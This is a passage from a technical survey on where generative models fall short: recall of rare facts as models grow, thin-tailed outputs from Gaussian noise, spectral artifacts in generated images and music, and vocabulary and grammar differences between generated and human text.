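The bound, however, depends on singletons as a share of all statements, and that share falls as the data grows. If the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^−z, with z above 1, the share shrinks as N^(1/z − 1), where N is the number of statements. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated z at about 1.24 for the concepts in scholarly works. If birthdays followed the same law, ten times as much data would reduce a singleton rate of 20% to about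 13%, and halving it would take about 36 times as much data. The closer z is to 1, the more slowly the share falls.

More parameters do not change the bound, because no network can store a date that was missing from its training data. They matter for facts that the data do contain, since a small model may fail to retain a fact even after seeing it many times. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to published articles. Most articles appear in several places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause when it does.

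Smith and colleagues tested this case directly by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checking almost 9,000 answers against library catalogs and other databases. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. Among 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the score rose with the logarithms of the parameter count and the number of works on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median correct reference from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base version.

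Even the largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored much lower on rare topics than on common ones. It scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic. The rounded coefficients in their paper give about 33 trillion. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models used in the fit.

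*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found the same pattern with 1,400 questions sorted into seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The gain depended strongly on how obscure the facts were.

| Level of obscurity | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
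|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Even the smaller models answer most of the easiest questions, so larger models have little room to improve on them. Nearly all the open models still fail on the most obscure facts. The design exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly large models could answer them and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

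Li also checked whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. If recall had improved as quickly as general ability per parameter, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On these questions, better training methods seem to have done little to make up for having fewer parameters.

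Models store some of the rare facts they get wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it when given the original passage up to that point, and as recalled if the model correctly answered four questions without the passage, two of them with the subject and the answer swapped. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without reasoning first. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

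This differs from Li's result partly because the facts are different. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so few of its facts are likely to be singletons, and a very large model has room for them. Li's hardest questions might require a model to identify a computer scientist with a few dozen citations. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked about little-known facts on which reliable sources disagree, and counted recall as complete only if the model gave all the verified accounts. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did this 5% of the time on average, and the best model with more than a trillion did it 52% of the time. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one verified account. Larger models therefore recall obscure facts much better, but a model that has stored a fact may still need help to produce it.

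### Why Gaussian noise gives thin tails

Some rare events in numerical data are extreme values, such as a stock market crash or an enormous insurance claim. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, if that probability is t^−3, a value above 100 occurs on average once in a million draws and a value above 1,000 once in a billion. The Gaussian noise that most generators start from has much thinner tails.

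A generator can stretch the noise, but usually only by a limited factor. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Networks built from ordinary layers are Lipschitz. To produce an extreme output, such a network needs an extreme input, and extreme Gaussian inputs are very improbable. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the standard bound. If m is the central value of the output,

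P(|output − m| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / 2L²).

With L = 10 and t = 100, this is about 4 in 10²², while the example above exceeds 100 once in a million draws. The same paper notes that starting from uniform noise does not avoid the problem, and that the argument extends to diffusion samplers. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves the general result that no Lipschitz map turns a light-tailed source into a heavy-tailed target.

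*Pareto GAN* (2021) shows the effect in a generative adversarial network, which turns noise into a sample in a single pass. The network was trained on data from a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails. It started from uniform noise, and every sample it generated was between −15 and 15, whereas about 4% of the values in a standard Cauchy distribution fall outside that range.

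A larger L shifts the problem to rarer events but doesn't remove it. To match the t^−3 example at the one-in-a-million level, a map from Gaussian noise needs a slope of about 165, and at the one-in-a-billion level it needs about 2,050. A network with steep enough slopes could be accurate for every event a user is likely to see, if it could learn those slopes from the few extreme examples in its data. The theorem has no direct bearing on pixels, which have a fixed maximum brightness, or on language models, which choose from a finite list of tokens. It matters mainly for data such as financial returns and weather extremes.

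*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes two ways around the limit. One is to start from heavy-tailed noise, as in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*. The other, which the 2024 paper adopts, is to use a map that is not Lipschitz, with a final layer that stretches the tails. In *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, Pachebat (2026) objects that heavy-tailed noise can make training unstable and that the stretching layer requires an estimate of how heavy the tails are.

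Pachebat instead replaces each value x with sign(x) · log(1 + |x|), trains an ordinary generator on the transformed data, and reverses the transformation on the generator's output. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is much easier to learn. In 2,880 runs on artificial data with up to 100 dimensions, this method beat specialized alternatives on measures of extreme values and was the only one that never diverged badly.

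The limit still applies, because an exponential tail is also heavier than a Gaussian one, but the required slopes become easy to reach. In the t^−3 example, the generator now needs a slope of about 1.65 at the one-in-a-million level and 2.05 at one in a billion.

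## Spectra and noise in generated images and audio

Theory predicts that image and sound generators will be weakest in fine detail. Researchers have tested this directly by measuring power spectra, and have found spectral errors in every major family of generator. In several cases, they traced an error to one component of the network by changing only that component.

### How to compute a power spectrum

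A Fourier transform splits a grayscale image into wave patterns, each with some number of cycles across the image and some number down it. The power of a pattern is the square of its amplitude. A pattern with 3 cycles across and 4 down has a frequency of √(3² + 4²) = 5, the same as a pattern with 5 cycles across and none down. Combining the power of all patterns with the same frequency, whatever their direction, gives a single curve called the radial power spectrum. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, write it as

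S(f) = ∫ |F(f cos φ, f sin φ)|² dφ,

where F is the Fourier transform and φ runs over all directions. They divide the curve by its value at frequency zero, which puts different images on one scale.

In photographs, the curve falls steeply. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, cite several earlier studies in which the average spectrum of natural images roughly follows a power law:

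S(f) ∝ 1/f^α, with α close to 2.

In a photograph, doubling the spatial frequency cuts the power to a quarter. If the photograph is 256 pixels wide, the finest pattern has 128 cycles and about 1/16,000 of the power of a pattern with one cycle. A generator could double the power of the finest patterns, or lose them altogether, and change the pixel values very little.

The radial curve combines all directions, which hides some errors. Photographs have more power in horizontal and vertical patterns than in diagonal ones, but the curve doesn't show this difference. It can also hide a few isolated peaks by combining them with hundreds of ordinary patterns at the same frequency. Several studies therefore also examine the full two-dimensional spectrum.

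### Measurements from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. Durall and colleagues compared faces generated by four kinds of GAN with the celebrity photographs used to train them. None of the four GANs reproduced the way power falls at the highest frequencies in photographs.

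Frank and colleagues averaged two-dimensional spectra over 10,000 images from each source. Faces from StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic portraits, had too much power at high frequencies and a grid-like pattern across the whole spectrum. Grids were also common in the spectra of dog pictures from four GANs that had done well in a public competition, although StyleGAN came closer to the spectrum of real images than the others.

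Diffusion models also leave artifacts in their images. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,000 images from each of fifteen generators, including GANs, diffusion models and systems that generate compressed codes. Corvi and colleagues subtracted a denoised copy from each image and studied the noise residual, because the depicted scene otherwise hides faint patterns. For most generators, the spectrum of the residuals had strong peaks. Some recent generators left weaker peaks, but their images still showed regular patterns in the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly pixels a fixed distance apart resemble each other. The generators also had particular trouble with detail along the diagonals.

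The direction of the error varies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, found that diffusion images had too little power at middle and high frequencies, and that the shortfall grew with frequency. They describe the images as smoother than photographs and lacking fine detail. The models they studied were fairly old, among them ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

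Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google released in 2025, has the opposite fault. In *Scientific Image Synthesis*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared its scientific diagrams with real ones. The low frequencies agreed well, but the generated diagrams consistently had more high-frequency energy, which they call artificial sharpness. However, their prompts asked for a clean textbook style, and a crisp black line has more high-frequency energy than the same line in a scan. Some of the excess may therefore come from the prompts and the scanning, and the result may not apply to photographs.

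Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, saw both kinds of error in a single comparison, with some generators producing too much high-frequency energy and others too little. What the generated images had in common was the shape of the curve at its very end. The power of real photographs kept falling up to the highest frequency, while the power of generated images fell and then turned upward. Li and colleagues measure this upturn as

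Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ),

where ρ is the frequency as a fraction of the highest one, and the minimum covers the high-frequency tail. Δ is zero if the curve falls all the way, and 0.3 if the power at the end is twice the minimum. They found an upturn in GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, and also in real photographs after an image encoder had compressed them and its decoder had restored them. Unprocessed photographs had essentially none.

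A generator can produce too little fine detail overall but too much at the highest frequencies. Finding the causes requires experiments that change one part of the generator at a time.

### Changing only the last upsampling step

Upsampling is an obvious possible cause, and generators do it in two main ways. One is transposed convolution, which inserts zeros between the known values and then applies a learned filter that replaces each value with a weighted sum of nearby values. The other is interpolation, which fills in new values by copying the nearest known value or averaging the neighboring ones, and is followed by a learned filter.

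Zero insertion turns the flat row of pixels 5, 5, 5 into 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which is an average of 2.5 plus a wave that alternates between +2.5 and −2.5. This wave is the finest pattern a row of pixels can hold. Copying the nearest value instead gives 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which has no such wave. The learned filter could remove the wave by adding each pair of neighbors, but it has to learn to do so.

Durall and colleagues tested single upsampling units by shrinking real images to half size and training a small network to restore them. Transposed convolutions added large amounts of high-frequency noise, while interpolation left too little high-frequency power. These results show that the upsampling method alone can determine whether high-frequency power is too high or too low, although it may not explain the direction of the error in every generator.

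Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) made the same change inside complete GANs in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*. They altered only the last upsampling step, reasoning that a generator's inner layers work at lower resolution and cannot directly produce the highest frequencies. They trained three GANs on 128×128 images of celebrity faces. The GANs had identical architectures but different losses, and each came in 13 versions, which varied the upsampling method, the size of the filters after it and the number of filter layers.

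| Last upsampling step | Training runs | Runs with a distorted high-frequency spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero insertion, including the original transposed convolution | 15 | 15 |
| Interpolation (nearest or bilinear) | 24 | 2 |

Larger filters and additional filter layers did not remove the distortion in the versions with zero insertion. FID scores were similar across all 39 runs, so the distortion is not a side effect of poorly trained models. The experiment's weakness is that Chandrasegaran and colleagues judged by eye whether a generated curve matched the real one.

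With interpolation, the small networks of Durall and colleagues produced too little fine detail, but these GANs did not. The training loss may explain the difference. The small networks minimized squared error, which tends to blur fine detail. A GAN's second network can penalize an image for being too smooth, so training can push the filters to restore detail.

The fix is also less complete than the radial curves suggest, because a curve that combines all directions can look right while a grid of isolated peaks remains. Frank and colleagues found such grids in the spectra of BigGAN, ProGAN and StyleGAN, even though all three already used interpolation. When they retrained StyleGAN on 256×256 bedroom images with three upsampling methods, the grids became fainter as the smoothing filter grew larger.

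Corvi and colleagues found a similar dependence in latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code that a decoder turns into an image. Two models enlarged the code by a factor of 4 in each direction, and their spectra had peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel, which correspond to a pattern that repeats every four pixels. A third model used a factor of 8 and had peaks at multiples of 1/8. The third model was also trained on different images, but this probably matters little, because the first two had different training sets from each other and their peaks were in the same places.

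### How a nonlinearity creates harmonics

The upturn that Li and colleagues found also occurs in generators without zero insertion in their last upsampling step, so it needs another explanation. They propose that it comes from the activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to each value separately between its filters.

A filter can strengthen or weaken a wave, but it cannot create a frequency that its input lacks. An activation function can. If the function squares each value, a wave with frequency k becomes

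cos²(kt) = ½ + ½ cos(2kt),

which contains a new wave, or harmonic, with twice the frequency. After three such layers, a pattern with 10 cycles across the image has produced one with 80. Li and colleagues prove the general version for polynomial activation functions. If the highest power in the polynomial is d, each layer multiplies the highest frequency by d, and L layers multiply it by d^L.

The strength of the top harmonic depends on the network's learned filters as well as its structure. In the example with three squaring layers, doubling the first filter's response to the 10-cycle wave multiplies the power of the 80-cycle harmonic by 65,536, while doubling the last filter's response to the 40-cycle wave multiplies it by 16.

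Li and colleagues tested this on the decoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model. They replaced the decoder's activation function, SiLU, with the identity function, which leaves every value unchanged, and passed real photographs and artificial noise through the altered network. The upturn almost disappeared. Replacing SiLU with ReLU or LeakyReLU made the upturn stronger. This fits the explanation, because both functions have a sharp corner at zero and so produce more high harmonics than SiLU, which is smooth. Replacing the trained weights with random ones weakened the upturn substantially.

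The experiment shows that the upturn needs nonlinear activations, but removing them isn't a practical fix, because a decoder without them can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, which isn't enough to do its job. Li and colleagues describe no retraining after the swap, so the results for ReLU and LeakyReLU may partly reflect weights trained with a different activation function. Their theory also leaves out upsampling, attention and normalization, and SiLU is not a polynomial. Cameras also apply nonlinear processing, such as brightness correction, but not in a long chain of learned filters, which Li and colleagues think is why photographs have no upturn.

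### Evenly spaced peaks in generated music

Zero insertion leaves even clearer artifacts in audio. Many music generators produce their waveforms with the decoder of a neural codec, a network trained to compress and restore audio. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Afchar and colleagues (2025) calculated where the decoder's transposed convolutions should produce peaks in the spectrum.

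The main example is EnCodec, a codec whose decoder has four transposed convolutions with strides, or upsampling factors, of 8, 5, 4 and 2. Together they upsample by a factor of 320, so the decoder produces 48,000 audio samples per second from 150 values per second in each channel of the code.

Suppose one channel is constant, with every value equal to 1. The first layer inserts seven zeros after each value, which gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on, at 1,200 values per second. This pattern repeats 150 times a second, so it can contain only multiples of 150 Hz. A signal with 1,200 values per second can represent frequencies up to 600 Hz. The zero-filled signal therefore has five equally strong peaks, at 0, 150, 300, 450 and 600 Hz, while the input had only the one at 0 Hz.

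The same thing happens to any signal, because the spectrum of a sampled signal repeats at every multiple of its sampling rate f. Inserting k − 1 zeros between successive samples brings k of these copies into the representable range, so a peak at zero in the original becomes ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks spaced f apart. Real channels are not constant, but music has most of its energy at low frequencies, and the network's layers add constant offsets that strengthen the peak at zero.

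Each later layer copies the peaks that it receives:

| Layer | Stride | Values per second after the layer | Highest frequency | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,200 | 600 Hz | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6,000 | 3,000 Hz | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 24,000 | 12,000 Hz | 81 |
| 4 | 2 | 48,000 | 24,000 Hz | 161 |

The learned filter after each zero insertion could in principle remove the copies, but it typically has only three to seven weights. Its effect therefore changes slowly with frequency, and it cannot easily cut out a narrow peak without affecting the music around it. A filter of eight equal weights would work for the first layer because it would fill each gap with copies of the preceding value, which is nearest-neighbor interpolation.

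Afchar and colleagues argue that linear interpolation would not change their result, since it is zero insertion followed by a triangular filter that the next filter can absorb. This seems too pessimistic, because the triangular filter's response is zero at exactly the frequencies where the copies of a constant fall, so it should cancel those peaks. That would agree with the GAN experiments, in which interpolation usually worked.

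The derivation does not show that the peaks survive the activation functions and other layers of a real decoder, so Afchar and colleagues tested this. They trained another codec, DAC, four times with the same configuration, twice on one music collection with different random starting weights and once on each of two other collections. They averaged the spectrum of each reconstructed track over time, which smooths out the melody, and subtracted the local minima so that narrow peaks stood out. All four versions had peaks at the same frequencies, with slightly different heights.

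The theory cannot be checked as strictly on commercial systems, because their designs are secret, but tracks from Suno and Udio, two popular music services, do contain peaks. A classifier that had learned the peaks of Suno v3.5 and Udio 130 also recognized tracks from older Suno versions but missed most of those from Udio 32. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio changed its architecture between its two models. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) reports that Suno v5 still leaves a characteristic pattern, with peaks near 8 and 11.2 kHz. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten music generators, lists regular spectral patterns from upsampling among the recurring flaws.

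A decoder can leave detectable traces in music that no model composed. In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) passed the separate instrument recordings of 240 professionally produced songs through EnCodec. A classifier trained on EnCodec's traces in other music scored the untouched songs near 0 and the fully reconstructed ones near 1.

The traces were clearest in drums and guitars. In drums, the smoothed curve of spectral peaks was higher than that of the real recordings from about 2,500 Hz upward. In guitars, it was lower between about 500 and 1,500 Hz. Bass hardly changed, probably because most of its energy is at low frequencies. Since the codes came from real performances, even a perfect code generator would leave the same traces if it used this decoder.

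### Sensor noise and what replaces it

The pixels in a camera's sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, so every photograph the camera takes contains the same faint, irregular pattern, known as photo-response non-uniformity. Forensic examiners use this pattern to link a photograph to a particular camera.

*On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) applies the same method to generators. It treats the noise residual of each image as the sum of a fixed pattern F, which every image from the source shares, and a random part W that changes from image to image:

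R = F + W.

Averaging the residuals of N images leaves F and cancels most of W, whose contribution shrinks as 1/√N. With the study's 1,000 images, it falls about 32-fold. The spectrum of F had strong peaks for all the GANs and for three diffusion models, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. These peaks mean that the images from each of these models share a pattern that repeats at regular intervals.

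A generator's pattern comes from its architecture, while a camera's comes from the individual device. Corvi and colleagues found similar artifacts in Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, two image generators with the same basic architecture but different training data. A generator has no sensor, and if its training pictures come from thousands of cameras, they share no sensor pattern for it to learn.

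Generators can learn a regular pattern that their training pictures share. JPEG compression processes a picture in blocks of 8×8 pixels and leaves a faint grid along the block edges. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in images from two diffusion models and traced it to their training set of bedroom photographs, all compressed at the same quality setting. The same two types of model produced no grid after training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection in which JPEG traces were barely visible. The grid in the generated bedroom pictures therefore matches the training data, although it differs from uncompressed photographs.

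Compression after generation can also hide a generator's pattern. When Corvi and colleagues strongly compressed Stable Diffusion images, the JPEG grid completely covered the original traces. Measurements on untouched output therefore show what a generator produces, but images online may have quite different spectra.

All these methods concern the fixed pattern. The random grain in each photograph, which comes from the sensor's electronics and chance variation in the light, cancels in the average along with W, so the averages cannot be used to check whether generators reproduce that grain at the right strength.

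### Redesign or more scale

None of the experiments on spectra varied the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training compute by itself. They show that particular design changes work, but they do not prove that scale would fail.

The derivation fills most of that gap for the evenly spaced peaks. The strides fix the positions of the peaks, so a larger training run cannot move them as long as the decoder keeps the same layers. Training can change their heights, and a decoder could learn filters that cancel them, but the usual losses barely penalize the peaks because they contain so little of the total energy. Chandrasegaran and colleagues make a similar point about GANs, whose training objectives include no requirement on the spectrum.

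Durall and colleagues added a loss term that compares the radial spectrum of generated images with the average spectrum of real ones. In the small restoration network, the term failed when only 3×3 filters followed the upsampling, even with three layers of them, but it greatly reduced the error with three layers of 5×5 filters. The same combination brought the spectra of complete GANs close to those of real faces. The larger filters add parameters at the one place in the network where the error arises. Enlarging the rest of the generator would not have had the same effect on the last upsampling step.

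A change in design can also remedy the blur from a decoder trained on squared error. Shirvani describes PixelVAE, in which the latent code supplies the overall content and the decoder predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The decoder can then produce one sharp version of a texture.

It is less clear whether scale would fix the shortfall in diffusion images. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the training loss, which weights all noise levels equally even though the last denoising steps, which produce most of the fine detail, are the hardest to learn. They also found that images came closer to the real spectrum when the model used more denoising steps, which takes more computation per image but no additional training. Their results are consistent with an earlier finding by Falck and colleagues that noise shaped like the image spectrum, along with a matching loss, largely removed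 the error at the highest frequencies. Longer training could still reduce the shortfall where models have not finished learning fine detail.

The upturn at the end of the spectrum has no tested remedy. It depends on the activation functions and the trained weights, so a smoother function, a different training loss or a larger decoder might reduce it.

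## Vocabulary, grammar and predictability of generated text

Researchers measure gaps in vocabulary, grammar and predictability by comparing generated text with human text. The size of a gap depends on which human texts they choose and what they ask the model to write.

### Common words, rare words and phrases

Zipf's law is the observation that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Frequency plotted against rank on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with a slope of −1. Beyond the few thousand most common words, the line gets steeper.

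Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, split the line at the 2,000th word and measured each part separately. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, rewrite eight collections of human texts without changing the meaning, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. For a ninth comparison, they used a public set of questions with 58,500 human answers and 26,900 ChatGPT answers. The table gives the steepness of the line for five of the nine comparisons.

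| Collection | Common words, human | Common words, generated | Rare words, human | Rare words, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Web passages | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.65 | 1.77 |
| Encyclopedia passages | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.42 | 1.48 |
| Scientific papers | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.73 | 1.79 |
| ChatGPT and human answers | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

In all nine comparisons, word frequency fell more steeply among rare words in generated text than in human text, and in eight it fell less steeply among common words. In the forum answers, the 20,000th most common word is about 45 times less frequent than the 2,000th in the human texts and 71 times less frequent in the rewritten ones. The models therefore spread their usage more evenly over common words and use rare words less. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on the three collections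 they tested with those models. The ChatGPT comparison is less exact because the human side has twice as many answers, and the slope among rare words depends on sample size.

On average, generated documents still had a more varied vocabulary than their human counterparts. Both findings can be true if a model uses synonyms to avoid repeating a word within a document but uses the same synonyms in every document.

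Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, extended the comparison to phrases by counting every sequence of one to four words in 8 million words of human text and 8 million words from a variety of models, all from a public collection. The paper does not report the sampling settings.

| Length of sequence | Distinct sequences, human | Distinct sequences, generated | Share that repeats an earlier sequence, human | Share that repeats an earlier sequence, generated |
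|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 122,758 | 46,260 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 2 words | 1,923,405 | 1,249,862 | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| 3 words | 4,645,899 | 3,389,498 | 34.4% | 52.7% |
| 4 words | 5,892,513 | 4,647,626 | 11.3% | 31.2% |

Massaro concludes that generated and human text diverge more as word sequences get longer, but this depends on the measure. For single words, the fitted line is 1.24 times as steep for generated text as for human text, and for four-word sequences it is 2.1 times as steep. But the absolute difference between the slopes is largest for single words. The shortfall in distinct items is also largest there, with the models using only 38% as many different words as people did. For phrases, the difference is clearest in the rate of repetition. Nearly a third of the four-word sequences in the generated text had occurred before, compared with a ninth in the human text. The models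 wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, and people wrote it 870 times.

Some of this repetition may come from how the collection was built. Its compilers gave the same prompts to several models, and answers to the same prompt will share phrases because they share a subject.

### Grammatical features

The linguist Douglas Biber compiled a list of grammatical and lexical features, such as past-tense verbs, passives and hedges, whose rates differ between kinds of speech and writing. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (*Do LLMs write like humans?*, 2024) used 66 of these features to compare six models with human authors. The models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions.

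Reinhart and colleagues took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts. They gave each model the first chunk and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared its output with the human author's second chunk. After they dropped refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, with GPT-4o the highest at 5.3 times. This sentence by GPT-4o contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o also used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as people did and joined phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often. It used passives that don't name who acted about half as often as people did. These rates are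 typical of dense, noun-heavy prose, which the tuned models produced even when they were continuing informal speech.

Individual words deviated much further. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Some obscenities were more than 100 times rarer than in the human texts. In the base versions of Llama 3, the most overused words were instead mostly accidents, such as the name Deborah, which the 8-billion-parameter model repeated 308 times in one document. The base models' grammatical rates were also much closer to the human ones, which suggests that post-training causes most of the gap. The larger model of each pair had much the same deviations as the smaller one.

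The human texts in this comparison include podcast transcripts, blog posts, film scripts and academic articles, according to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025), which reused the corpus. The fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright and so mostly old. If a model continues an old novel in modern prose, the resulting gap will have little to do with how people write now.

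One result seems to contradict the finding about participial clauses. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) used a detailed computer grammar of English to analyze opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles and the openings six models wrote when given the headline and first three words. In samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists used 1,736 participial clauses and the models 1,116 on average.

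Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of models. Four of the six were the original LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, which had no instruction tuning. Reinhart and colleagues also found no large excess in base models. The journalists also wrote longer sentences, which leave more room for extra clauses, and the two studies define the construction differently. An excess of participial clauses is therefore a trait of instruction-tuned models, not of generated text in general.

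### Seven models in five registers

In a continuation test, the model is given a sample of the right style. Nieth and colleagues made the task harder by describing the situation instead, so the model had to work out how people write in it. As described earlier, they used 67 features, 600 texts per register and a baseline comparing human texts with other human texts, and every model fell outside the human range.

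Nieth and colleagues generated texts with seven instruction-tuned models: Qwen 3 (8 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Apertus (70 billion). They sampled at a temperature of 1 with no other restriction, so the texts reflect the models' full distributions. They cut all texts to 400 to 440 words, and the human texts all predate the release of ChatGPT.

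| Register | Human texts | What the model received | Closest to human | Also overused in this register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcribed British recordings | Speakers, setting and topics | Qwen | Prepositions moved forward, as in "to whom" |
| Academic writing | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Title and abstract | Apertus | Split infinitives, phrases joined by "and" |
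| How-to articles | wikiHow | Title and headline | Apertus | Nouns |
| Fiction | Stories from an online forum | The prompt the human writer had | Qwen | Past participle clauses |
| News | BBC articles | A one-sentence summary | Qwen | Clauses with "that" as subject |

Some differences from human text appeared in almost every register. The models used more present participial clauses and nominalizations than people did, as Reinhart and colleagues also found, though the Qwen models did not overuse them in fiction. Most models also used more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs. In conversation, every model's text was more informational and less personal than real talk.

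The small Qwen models led in three registers, so the number of parameters did not determine the ranking, and a user cannot pick the most human-like model by its size. Models from the same family also resembled each other even when their sizes were very different.

Better prompts did not close the gap either. Nieth and colleagues reworded the conversation prompt four times, which changed the distances but not the ranking. Adding one to three human examples usually helped a little. It helped a lot only for the 8-billion-parameter Llama in fiction and news, where that model had started far from the human texts.

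### Variation between texts

A model can get the average rates right and still write texts that are too much alike. Nieth and colleagues added up the variances of all 67 features and found that the models varied less than people in four of the five registers. In the fifth, conversation, the models varied more than the human recordings. In academic writing, Apertus and the small Llama were within the human range.

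Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the constructions used by 12 individual journalists and by the models. The journalists differed more from each other than from the models, and the models hardly differed among themselves.

A program that wrote like the average journalist would produce this result. If individual styles scatter independently around an average, the mean squared distance between two people is twice that between a person and the average. A generated article can therefore match one journalist's style better than a colleague's article does, while a thousand generated articles are far too uniform to be mistaken for a newsroom's work.

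Pooling several models restores some of the missing variety. In the same study, each model's 25,000 sentences lacked 5,300 to 6,200 dictionary entries that the journalists used and contained only 2,000 to 2,700 that the journalists did not. A sample of the same size drawn from all six models lacked only 1,721 of the journalists' entries and contained 2,398 that the journalists did not use.

Generated text can also show less contrast between registers. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, collected 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries and had ChatGPT-3.5 write on the same topics with two prompts. They measured the rates of 27 common words, such as "the", "that" and "not", and reduced them to two summary dimensions. On the first dimension, the human essays differed clearly from the human encyclopedia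 entries. ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable on that dimension with one prompt. With the other they differed, but less than the human texts did. Because the samples are small and the model is old, the effect of the prompt is a more useful finding than the reduced contrast itself.

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues also found, in a larger sample of more than 880,000 texts, that language models make writing styles more similar while leaving the overall meaning intact, according to a summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

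### Compression and entropy

Compression and entropy measure how predictable a text is without singling out any word or construction. Studies that use them have reached conflicting results on whether generated text is more predictable than human text.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, used gzip, a common file-compression program that replaces a string of characters with a reference when the same string has occurred shortly before. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a lower ratio means a more repetitive text. They compressed the continuations that Reinhart and colleagues collected, keeping only texts of 466 to 489 words because the ratio depends on length. In a balanced sample of 1,000 documents per group, the generated texts had a lower median ratio than the human texts. The gap grew with length, and after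 about 20 sentences the ratio leveled off for human texts but kept falling for generated ones.

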